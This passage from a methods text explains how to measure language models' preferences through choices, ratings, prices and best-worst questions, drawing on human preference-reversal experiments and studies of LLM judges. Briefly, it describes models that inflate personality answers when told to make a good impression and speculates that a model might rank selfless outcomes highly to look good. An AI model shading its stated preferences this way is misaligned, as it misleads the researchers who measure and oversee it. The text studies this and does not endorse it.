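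Refusals probably depend on what the set contains, so discarding the affected sets would disproportionately remove the most harmful outcomes. Asking again until the model complies, as Bagdon and colleagues did with unusable answers, hides the refusals unless the researcher reports how often this was necessary. If the model names a best outcome but no worst, that choice is still a valid pick from several options and can go into the same fit as the complete answers.

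A researcher could also drop the second question. *UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization* (2025) describes a "Best-Only" version of MaxDiff, designed for people who use screen readers. This version avoids the word "worst" and the refusals, but gives little information about the items at the bottom of the list. In the running example, a model would pick C as the best in about 9 of 100 answers and D in about 3, too few to estimate the gap between them reliably.

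## Numeric ratings of single outcomes

When a language model rates a single outcome, say from 1 to 7, its rating depends on both how strongly it prefers the outcome and how it uses the scale, such as how good an outcome must be to get a 6 instead of a 5. A statistical model for ratings has to separate the two.

### From a noisy utility to a number

An ordered-response model does this with cut points, which divide the range of the noisy utility (V plus noise) into intervals, one for each rating. A seven-point scale has six cut points, c₂ to c₇, and the rating is at least k whenever the noisy utility lies above c_k. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, this gives the ordered logit:

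P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V − c_k))

The probability of exactly 6 is the probability of at least 6 minus the probability of 7. Assuming normally distributed noise gives a very similar model, the ordered probit.

Suppose the cut points are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The new species (A) has a utility of 2, so it gets at least a 6 with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.622, and a 7 with probability 0.378. It therefore gets exactly 6 in about 24 per cent of answers.

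Now suppose the language model is more generous. The cut point for a 7 lies at −1, and the others follow below it at −2, −3 and so on down to −6. The utilities are the same as before:

| Outcome | Utility | Average rating, centred cut points | Chance of a 7, generous cut points | Average rating, generous cut points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new species) | 2 | 5.70 | 0.953 | 6.92 |
| B (infographic) | 1 | 4.89 | 0.881 | 6.81 |
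| C (world record) | 0 | 4.00 | 0.731 | 6.54 |
| D (kayak) | −1 | 3.11 | 0.500 | 6.04 |

The generous cut points produce a ceiling effect, with 7 the most likely rating for all four outcomes. At a temperature of 0 the model would give four 7s, and even with sampling, A and B would both get a 7 about 84 per cent of the time. Yet with the same utilities, the model picks A over B in 73 per cent of pairwise choices and A over D in 95 per cent.

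The missing information is still present, but only in how often the model gives each rating. The log-odds of a 7 are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four outcomes, which exactly matches the spacing of the utilities. A researcher can recover this spacing by asking the model many times or by reading its probability for each digit.

### Equal steps and the midpoint

Many studies average the raw ratings without using cut points. In the generous example, A's average is only 0.12 above B's, while C's is 0.50 above D's, although both gaps in utility are 1. Averaging treats every step on the scale as the same size, which is badly wrong near the ceiling.

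People also differ in what they require for each rating. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, point out that one reviewer gives five stars to anything that is not bad while another reserves them for products that exceed expectations. A finer scale does not necessarily help. When people judged 100 product reviews for *Baby Bear*, their ratings on a seven-point scale and on a continuous slider both correlated at 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings.

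Unlike choices, ratings can provide a neutral point. If the label on 4 is "neither desirable nor undesirable", the neutral zone lies between the cut points for 4 and 5. With the centred cut points, this zone runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the world record is neutral and the kayak is slightly bad. With the generous cut points, it runs from −4 to −3, so all four outcomes are good.

But a language model that likes all four outcomes would produce the same ratings as one that favours high numbers, and no ordered-response model can distinguish the two from these data alone.

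### Bunching on a few numbers

Most recent evidence on how language models use scales comes from studies in which they judge texts rather than outcomes. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 15,406 chatbot answers for quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75 to 99.6 per cent of their scores were multiples of five.

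Gondara and colleagues measured how fine a scale is in practice as 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If a model used ten scores equally often, this figure would be 10.

| Scale | Chance that two answers tie | Effective number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 |

The longer scale has about twenty times as many numbers but only two to three times the resolution. The models always gave their single most likely answer, so sampling would probably break some of the ties.

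Models' ratings cluster at different points on the scale depending on the model and the task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found scores concentrated near the top. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two answers a higher score in only 50.1 per cent of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9 per cent. By contrast, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided both extremes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 25.4 per cent of people's ratings of dialogue were a 4 or 5, while the share for each of five model judges was at most 9.3 per cent for any trait.

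An ordered-response model can account for all of these patterns, because a rarely used number corresponds to a narrow interval between two cut points. But it cannot recover differences between outcomes that always get the same rating. If a language model rates 40 of 500 outcomes 85 every time, the order of those 40 remains unknown.

### The numbers on the scale

Changing the scale can change the answers even when the question stays the same. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed whole numbers only or any number, and either included negative numbers or did not. After converting every score to a range from 0 to 1, they compared scales that differed in one respect:

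| What changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The categories were low, middle and high, each covering a third of the range. Some of the movement in ratings is due to rounding, because a mildly positive text must be rated either neutral or fully positive on a three-point scale. Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference.

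The task mattered much more, with 29 to 40 per cent of texts changing category for toxicity but only 8 to 10 per cent for sentiment. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, and on scales with negative numbers the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" rather than as the midpoint. Sentiment, like desirability, runs from negative to positive, so the sentiment result is probably the better guide for preference studies.

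Negative numbers can still move the neutral point. Jo and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models' scores for news summaries also depended on whether a five-point scale was numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7.

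Unusual scales change ratings the most. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to six benchmarks on 13 scales. Compared with a 0-to-5 scale, 14.2 per cent of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 24.0 per cent did on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Even on a 0-to-10 scale, between 4.8 per cent of scores (on mathematics problems) and 20.0 per cent (on following instructions) moved that much. Tasks that required more judgement were generally more sensitive to the scale, so preference ratings, which have no correct answer, may be especially sensitive.

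### Favouring one end

A respondent may also lean towards high or low numbers whatever the question. Psychologists detect this with reverse-keyed items. For example, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but a neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both shows a response bias.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be a model's average answer to the forward items and R its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones. Then

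trait = 3 + (F − R)/2, and bias = (F + R)/2 − 3.

A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. F and R should be negatively correlated across respondents if they differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

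Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end, so the bias is not simply a tendency to agree. The bias was smaller in proprietary models but did not disappear. Five small or mid-sized models gave the same number to every item.

These percentages measure differences between models, so they provide little information about how a single model orders its outcomes. If a model shifts all its ratings by one point, the order stays the same, except where outcomes become tied at the end of the scale. But the shift moves every outcome relative to the midpoint and makes one model appear to like everything more than another does.

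One possible correction is to reverse the scale in half the prompts, so that 1 means "very desirable" and 7 means "very undesirable", and then average the ratings. Suppose a model's unbiased rating of an outcome is 5, but it picks a number 1 too high on either scale. It answers 6 on the usual scale. On the reversed scale it answers 4 instead of 3, which converts back to 8 − 4 = 4. The average of 6 and 4 is 5. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not remove the problem, and they describe reversing it for half the items as untested.

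Ratings contain some real differences between models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words from ten open-weight models, on 14 dimensions such as concreteness and morality. They asked each question five times, which let them separate a model's judgement of a particular word from its general tendency to rate high or low and from random noise. On average, 32.1 per cent of the variance came from judgements that the models shared and 16.9 per cent from judgements specific to one model. The rest came from general rating tendencies and noise. The model-specific share was only 4.8 per cent for valence (how pleasant a word is), the dimension closest to desirability.

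### Adding grades to a pairwise choice

A graded pairwise question is a hybrid of a choice and a rating. It shows two outcomes and asks which one the model prefers and by how much, for example from 1 (the left one, by far) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right one, by far). The ordered logit still applies, with the gap between the two utilities in place of V:

P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_right − V_left − c_k))

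With the centred cut points from before and A on the right, the chance of a 7 is 0.182 against the infographic and 0.622 against the kayak. A single answer therefore gives some indication of how strong a preference is, which a forced choice does not, and the middle option can record indifference. The format still has no neutral point, since two terrible outcomes can be "about the same". It also brings back the problems with how models use numbers, and the researcher has to swap left and right as in any pairwise question.

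Formats based on comparison also cannot show that one respondent values an outcome more than another respondent does. Suppose two language models each choose one outcome from each of the six possible pairs of the four outcomes, and an outcome scores one point per win. One model would be delighted by all four outcomes, and the other hardly cares about any of them. If both have the same order of preference and answer consistently, both produce scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The total is always 6, so one outcome can only score higher if another scores lower. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they describe the pattern within one respondent.

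### Socially desirable answers

Psychologists accept this limit because forced choices make it harder to fake a good impression. A respondent can claim every virtue on a rating scale, but has to choose between two equally attractive statements when a question pairs them.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether this works for nine language models from 2025, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented personas with preset levels of five personality traits. It answered every question twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to make a really good impression.

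The questions presented 60 statements in two formats. In the Likert format, the model rated how accurately each statement described the persona, from 1 to 7. In the graded forced-choice format, the same statements appeared in 30 pairs, and the model indicated which one fitted better and by how much. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had first rated how socially desirable each statement was, from 1 to 9. An optimisation program then paired statements that differed in desirability by at most 0.18, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure".

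Okada and colleagues fitted an ordered logit to each format. For the Likert ratings they used the graded response model, in which a persona's trait level θ takes the place of utility:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − c_k))

Here *a* measures how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and is negative for reverse-keyed statements. Each statement has its own cut points, which the researchers could estimate because hundreds of combinations of model, persona and instruction answered it. A study of one model's preferences has too few respondents to do this, so it must assume that all outcomes share the same cut points.

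For the pairs they used an ordinal Thurstonian model. It replaces aθ with the difference between the two statements' values of aθ, divided by √2 to keep the two formats on a similar scale. This version has logistic noise, although Thurstonian models usually have normal noise.

Okada and colleagues measured the effect of the good-impression instruction as the average change in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. With Likert ratings, scores moved in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. Averaged over traits, the effect was above 0.5 for most models, the level at which they advise against using the scores. Matched pairs reduced the effect for every model, typically to below 0.5 and in some cases below 0.2, although a few models still showed a clear effect.

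Under the honest instruction, however, Likert scores often correlated more closely than matched-pair scores with the personas' true trait levels. With matched pairs, most models still had a correlation of at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison slightly favors the Likert format, because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 graded choices.

Part of the improvement seems to be built into the design. In each of the 30 published pairs, either both statements describe the desirable end of a trait or both describe the undesirable end. The instruction to look good makes a persona more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, open and calm all at once, so both sides of a pair shift together and the answer hardly changes. The fitted model can detect this shift only if one statement reflects its trait more strongly than the other. The matched pairs would therefore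 also tend to miss a persona who really is better on all five traits, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Okada and colleagues did not include unmatched pairs, so the study cannot show how much of the reduction came from matching and how much from comparison itself.

Matching is also harder to apply to preferences between outcomes. Desirability is a nuisance in a personality test, but it is close to what the researcher wants to measure in a preference study. The researcher would have to match outcomes on how good it looks to prefer them. A model trying to make a good impression might put the new species far above the kayak because the species benefits science and the kayak benefits only the model. Pairing only outcomes that look equally selfless would prevent this, but it would also remove every direct comparison between selfless and selfish outcomes, so the researcher could not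 place the two groups on one scale.

### Prices instead of ratings

Asking a language model for a price avoids some of these problems. Prices have no upper limit, their steps are equal by definition, and zero has a clear meaning. If the model's numbers reflected a single utility function, prices should be a good way to find it.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models judged a described person's preferences, not their own. Each prompt briefly described a person, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, and asked one of two questions. The first question asked for the most this person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. The second gave two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person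 indifferent between them.

The two questions should produce consistent answers. Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the tickets cost $360 and $380. The first flight leaves the traveller $40 better off and the second $70, so the second could cost $30 more before the two were equal. If the model answers −$10 when asked directly for that difference, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

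Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to each question. For each of nine combinations of a setting and a description, they found the set of dollar values, one per item, that best fit all the averages. They then simulated how large the remaining errors would be if such values existed and random variation were the only source of error. Five models failed this test in all nine combinations, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

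The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel figures are hard to compare with the others because the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23 questions, while the flight fit had 19 for 38.

The mismatch between the two kinds of question was common but seldom changed the preferred offer:

| Comparison | Answers differ by more than chance | Preferred offer clearly reverses |
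|---|---|---|
| Two single prices against one direct comparison | 41.7–87.5% | 2.1–12.5% |
| A chain of comparisons against one direct comparison | 6.2–68.8% | 0–4.2% |

The second row shows the sum of two answers, one comparing the first offer with an intermediate offer and the other comparing the intermediate offer with the last. The numbers were not always additive, even when they came from the same type of question.

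The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording per question and did not ask people the same questions, though people's stated prices are inconsistent too. Still, the results suggest that a model's numbers are a better guide to which of two options it will favour than to how much better that option is.

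## Why ratings and comparisons can disagree

A rating question shows one outcome alone, while a pairwise question shows two together. If the two formats differ only in noise, or in how high a language model tends to rate, they still share an ordering. But experiments on people suggest that the ordering can change too. A person may favour one option when comparing two and the other when judging each alone, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

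### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth nearly the same on average. One pair was:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

In one experiment, 173 students looked at pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

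Such answers can cost a person money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather play the safe bet. A dealer can sell them the long shot for $8, let them swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.90. The dealer then has both bets again, is $4.10 richer, and can repeat the trade. In a smaller experiment with real winnings, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose prices and choices had conflicted in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trade, and two kept their answers.

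Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and don't lower it enough for the odds. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. The students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the average payoff, while their prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. In another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts to lose affected people's choices but not their prices, and the amounts to win affected only their prices. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where people tended to choose the earlier payment but value the later one more highly.

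These experiments compare choices with prices, and ratings may not behave like prices. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the odds.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) gave a more general account in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988. They compared choice with matching, in which a respondent fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive, and argued that the most important attribute has more weight in choice. Suppose a buyer who cares most about quality is asked to match, and answers that a good laptop at $700 would be as attractive as a mediocre one at $500. If the good laptop costs $900, the buyer should then prefer the mediocre one, but may still choose the good one. Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and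 the Prominence Effect* that ratings fall between choices on one side and matching and prices on the other. Ratings should therefore disagree with choices less than prices do, at least when only the kind of answer differs.

### Judging alone and side by side

Replacing a pairwise question with a rating changes both the kind of answer the respondent gives and how many options they see. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish these two changes in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. In joint evaluation the respondent sees the options together, and in separate evaluation they see each one alone.

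Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked participants to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75 per cent found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent gave the second a higher rating. The two conditions differed both in whether participants saw the settlements together and in whether they compared or rated them.

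To isolate the effect of seeing options together, Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked for the same kind of answer throughout. Students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY and stated the salary they would pay. Some saw both candidates and others saw only one:

| | Experienced candidate | High-grade candidate |
|---|---|---|
| KY programs written | 70 | 10 |
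| Grade average (out of 5) | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Mean salary, side by side | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Mean salary, alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate in isolation. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade, but had little idea whether ten KY programs was a lot until they saw 10 next to 70.

Giving more weight to programming experience in side-by-side comparisons can reverse the order. If the difference in grades is worth $5,900 in both conditions, and students who see only one candidate ignore the programs, the high-grade candidate leads by $5,900 when each is judged alone. For the experienced candidate to lead by $2,000 side by side, the 60 extra programs must be worth $7,900, or about $132 each.

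If Hsee is right, giving people the missing background should remove the reversal. He tested this with two CD players. Player J had little distortion (0.003 per cent) but held only 5 discs, and Player S had more distortion (0.01 per cent) but held 20. He also told some participants that most players had between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent distortion.

| What participants knew | How they saw the players | Mean price for J | Mean price for S |
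|---|---|---|---|
| Less distortion is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Less distortion is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range as well | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range as well | Alone | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range was enough to bring the separate prices into line with the joint ones.

### From different weights to different orders

These findings support an argument against fitting one set of utilities to ratings and comparisons:

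1. Respondents weigh the attributes of an outcome differently when they judge it alone and when they compare it with another.
2. For some outcomes, the difference in weights is large enough to reverse their order.
3. A set of utilities, with one number per outcome, puts the outcomes in only one order.
4. So no single set of utilities fits both formats.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Suppose an outcome's utility is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure two attributes and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If comparing outcomes doubles both weights, every difference in utility doubles but the order stays the same, so only the scale parameter changes. The order can change only if the ratio between the weights changes. Even then, an outcome that is better on both attributes stays ahead as long as both weights are positive, so a reversal requires each outcome to be better on one attribute,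 such as one on experience and the other on grades.

The trade-off may involve an attribute that the researcher didn't think of. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of two servings of ice cream, 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People valued the larger serving more when they saw both, but the smaller one more when they saw only one. The amount of ice cream is hard to judge without a comparison, but it is easy to see whether a cup is overflowing.

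A researcher can avoid the conclusion by giving each outcome a separate utility for each question format. That would fit the reversals, but the researcher would have to give up the idea that an outcome has a single utility that any suitable question could measure.

### Could noise or scale use explain it?

A rival view is that the respondent has one preference ordering, and that ratings and comparisons disagree because some answers are mistakes or because the rating scale is too coarse, so two options get the same rating even though the respondent prefers one.

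Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes alone could explain their results. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of an error in choosing, and s the probability of an error in pricing. The students' answers were distributed as follows:

| | Priced safe bet higher | Priced long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safe bet | a = 0.085 | b = 0.425 |
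| Chose long shot | c = 0.031 | d = 0.459 |

If the errors are independent, then

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

and

(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s).

Dividing the first by the second gives p(1 − p), which here is 0.0258/0.088, or about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so no values of p, r and s fit the table exactly. Because 0.29 is not far above that limit, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the closest possible case, p = 0.5. Both kinds of reversal should then be equally common, whatever the error rates, but 42.5 per cent of the answers combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1 per cent did the opposite.

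When students reversed in the common direction, they had rated the strength of their choice at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), so they weren't indifferent either. The test assumes the same error rates for every student and pair, which is surely too simple, but the imbalance is so large that random mistakes are a poor explanation.

The rival view has much stronger support when language models judge text. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers individually from 0 to 100 and also compare them in 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs, it picked one 97.9 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5 per cent. The comparisons recovered differences missing from the scores, as one would expect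 if both formats drew on the same ordering and the scores were too coarse.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reviewing research papers. Comparisons agreed better with human scores than ratings did, but the advantage disappeared after adjusting for where on the scale each method placed its scores. The methods were about equally good at ordering the papers.

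Noise can also make comparisons look more informative than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, gave two sets of answers nearly equal scores, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, but often changed their verdicts when asked again about answers with almost the same score. An analyst who collected only one verdict per pair would see many disagreements between ratings and comparisons where the model had hardly any preference.

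### Distracting features

Comparison can also mislead a language model in a consistent direction. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave answers extra features that should not have affected their quality, then measured how judgments changed in each format. The judges were four open-weight Llama and Qwen models, now several generations old. In the pairwise format, a judge saw two answers in both orders and chose one or called a tie. In the scoring format, it scored one answer from 1 to 7.

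The main experiment used answers to open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. Then they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. They told it to keep the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip.

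| Feature added to the losing answer | Flips in pairwise choices | Flips in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Long-windedness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A second experiment used 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as including certain keywords. A program checked that both answers obeyed all three rules, and the judges were told to assess nothing else, so the answers were equal on the only criterion that counted. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of pairwise comparisons.

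Comparison can magnify a small difference because whatever the two answers share cancels out. Suppose two answers have the same content, worth 5 points, and one has an assertive tone that adds 0.2. Scored alone, they are worth 5 and 5.2, which both round to 5. Side by side, they differ only in tone, so a judge with little noise will pick the assertive answer every time.

This explanation doesn't require the weights to change. Tone is worth 0.2 in both formats, but it produces a tie in ratings and a win in comparisons. Coarse scores could produce at least part of the gap between 35 and 9 per cent, so the gap is weaker evidence for different orderings than it looks.

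A third experiment is harder to explain this way. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that obeyed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both formats generally identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the worse answer also had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of the scores hardly changed. If tone had the same weight in both formats, it should have closed some of the gaps in the scores too. An assertive tone seems to count for more when the answer is shown next to a plainer one.

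The same mechanism improved judgement in Hsee's experiments, where comparison helped students appreciate 60 extra programs, which a good employer would care about. Here it made judgement worse, because it led the judges to reward a tone they had been told to ignore. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, treats it as an open question whether either mode of evaluation is reliable.

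Two earlier studies of feedback for language models found disagreements of this kind. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) reported that pairwise judging strengthens language models' bias towards wordy and authoritative answers. Having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two reduced this bias.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) compared ratings with pairwise judgements, which it calls rankings, as feedback for training. The two formats implied different preferences 60 per cent of the time, for both human and AI judges. Two unrelated choices between a pair of answers would disagree only half the time, so many of these cases were probably ties in one format but not the other. But some of the disagreement followed a pattern. People rated denser answers higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing, so in this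 study the ratings favoured the more superficial quality.

The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared each model's answers with a reference answer, but not when evaluators rated the answers. A developer who tested with only one format could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which training data to collect.

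### From judging text to stating preferences

When a model's ratings and choices disagree, neither is clearly the mistake, because preferences have no stated criterion like the one given to a judge of text. With such a criterion, a researcher can decide in advance that tone is irrelevant.

Coarse scores should have almost the same effect in preference studies, because the effect depends on the form of the answer and not on its subject. Style may have a weaker effect, because outcomes in preference studies are usually single sentences in much the same style, whereas chatbot answers can run to several paragraphs. Outcomes still differ in other noticeable ways, such as whether they begin with "You" or contain a large number. Rewording an outcome without changing its meaning would show how much these features matter in each format.

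Attributes that are hard to judge alone could matter more in comparisons than in ratings. For example, a model that separately rates "A new reserve protects 900 hectares of wetland" and "A new reserve protects 300 hectares of wetland and has a footpath" might rate the second higher, because a footpath is pleasant and 900 hectares means little without a comparison. Side by side, the first reserve is obviously three times as large. A language model may have learned how large wetland reserves usually are, which would protect it from this error. Hsee's students lacked that protection because their task involved a fictional programming language.

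When a language model rates each outcome in a fresh prompt, its ratings are a purer case of separate evaluation than most ratings by people. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who rates several options in a row may remember the earlier ones and compare them with the later ones. The model can't make this comparison because each prompt contains only one outcome.

Reversals may still be uncommon. Ford and colleagues found few clear reversals when language models priced offers for a described person. Students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study contradicted themselves in about 46 per cent of cases, but the bets were designed to provoke reversals. An ordinary list of outcomes contains some pairs with a sharp trade-off and many without one, so how often ratings and choices agree will depend partly on which outcomes the researcher includes.

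## How to test whether two formats measure the same utilities

Two formats can draw on the same utilities and still order outcomes differently, because every estimate contains noise. They can also agree without sharing utilities, for example because the same bias affects both. A researcher can test for shared utilities by correcting the correlation between the two formats' estimates for noise, fitting one set of utilities to the answers from both formats, or using the answers in one format to predict those in the other.

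### Correcting a correlation for noise

Suppose the utilities from pairwise choices and the average ratings of the same outcomes have a correlation of 0.50. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, so the underlying quantities may agree more closely than that. A correction devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

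corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. If the reliability is 0.90 for the pairs and 0.60 for the ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.54, or about 0.68. With these reliabilities, two formats that measured the same utilities would have an observed correlation of about 0.73, so noise explains only part of the disagreement.

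A researcher can estimate reliability by running the whole measurement more than once. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of five runs and requires an average correlation above 0.80 between them. A researcher can also split one run in half and correlate the halves. Because each half has only half the data, their correlation r understates the reliability of the full run, which is about 2r/(1 + r). If the 0.60 for the ratings had come from two halves, the full set would have a reliability of 0.75, and the corrected correlation would be 0.61 instead of 0.68.

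The repeats must also vary whatever the researcher regards as noise. For example, rerunning identical prompts at a temperature of 0 gives a reliability close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect. Shuffling the order of the outcomes between runs might give a much lower reliability.

Corrected correlations are unstable when reliabilities are low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026) points out that the usual confidence interval for summary statistics ignores sampling error in the reliabilities, so it understates the uncertainty. A short list of outcomes adds more uncertainty. If 15 outcomes are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, the 95 per cent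 interval around an observed correlation of 0.50 runs from about −0.02 to 0.81 before any correction.

Collecting more data does not remove a bias that both formats share. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that Spearman's correction holds only when the errors are additive and uncorrelated. Suppose the true correlation between the utilities behind two formats is zero, but half of the variance in each format's scores comes from the same bias towards outcomes that begin with "You". The scores then correlate at 0.50. Because the bias is present in every repeat, both formats have high reliability, and the correction leaves the 0.50 almost unchanged.

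The opposite error occurs when responses in one format are a nonlinear function of the utilities. In the running example, the average ratings from the generous cut points have a correlation of only 0.96 with the underlying utilities, even without sampling error.

### One set of utilities for every format

A joint fit avoids that second error because it models how each format turns utilities into answers. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) counts two ways of asking as equivalent if the utilities they yield are proportional. If you plot the two sets of utilities against each other, as with best and worst picks, the points should then lie close to a straight line.

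The utilities need only be proportional because each format determines them only up to a unit. A joint fit therefore sets the scale parameter λ to 1 for one format and estimates it for the others. For all the formats together, the pooled likelihood is

L = L_pairs(V) × L_lists(λ₁V) × L_rankings(λ₂V) × L_best-worst(λ₃V) × L_ratings(λ₄V, c)

Each factor is the probability of all the answers in one format under that format's model: Bradley–Terry, multinomial logit, Plackett–Luce, a best-worst model or an ordered logit. The utilities V are the same in every model, and only the ratings model has cut points c. A fitting program searches for the values that maximize L.

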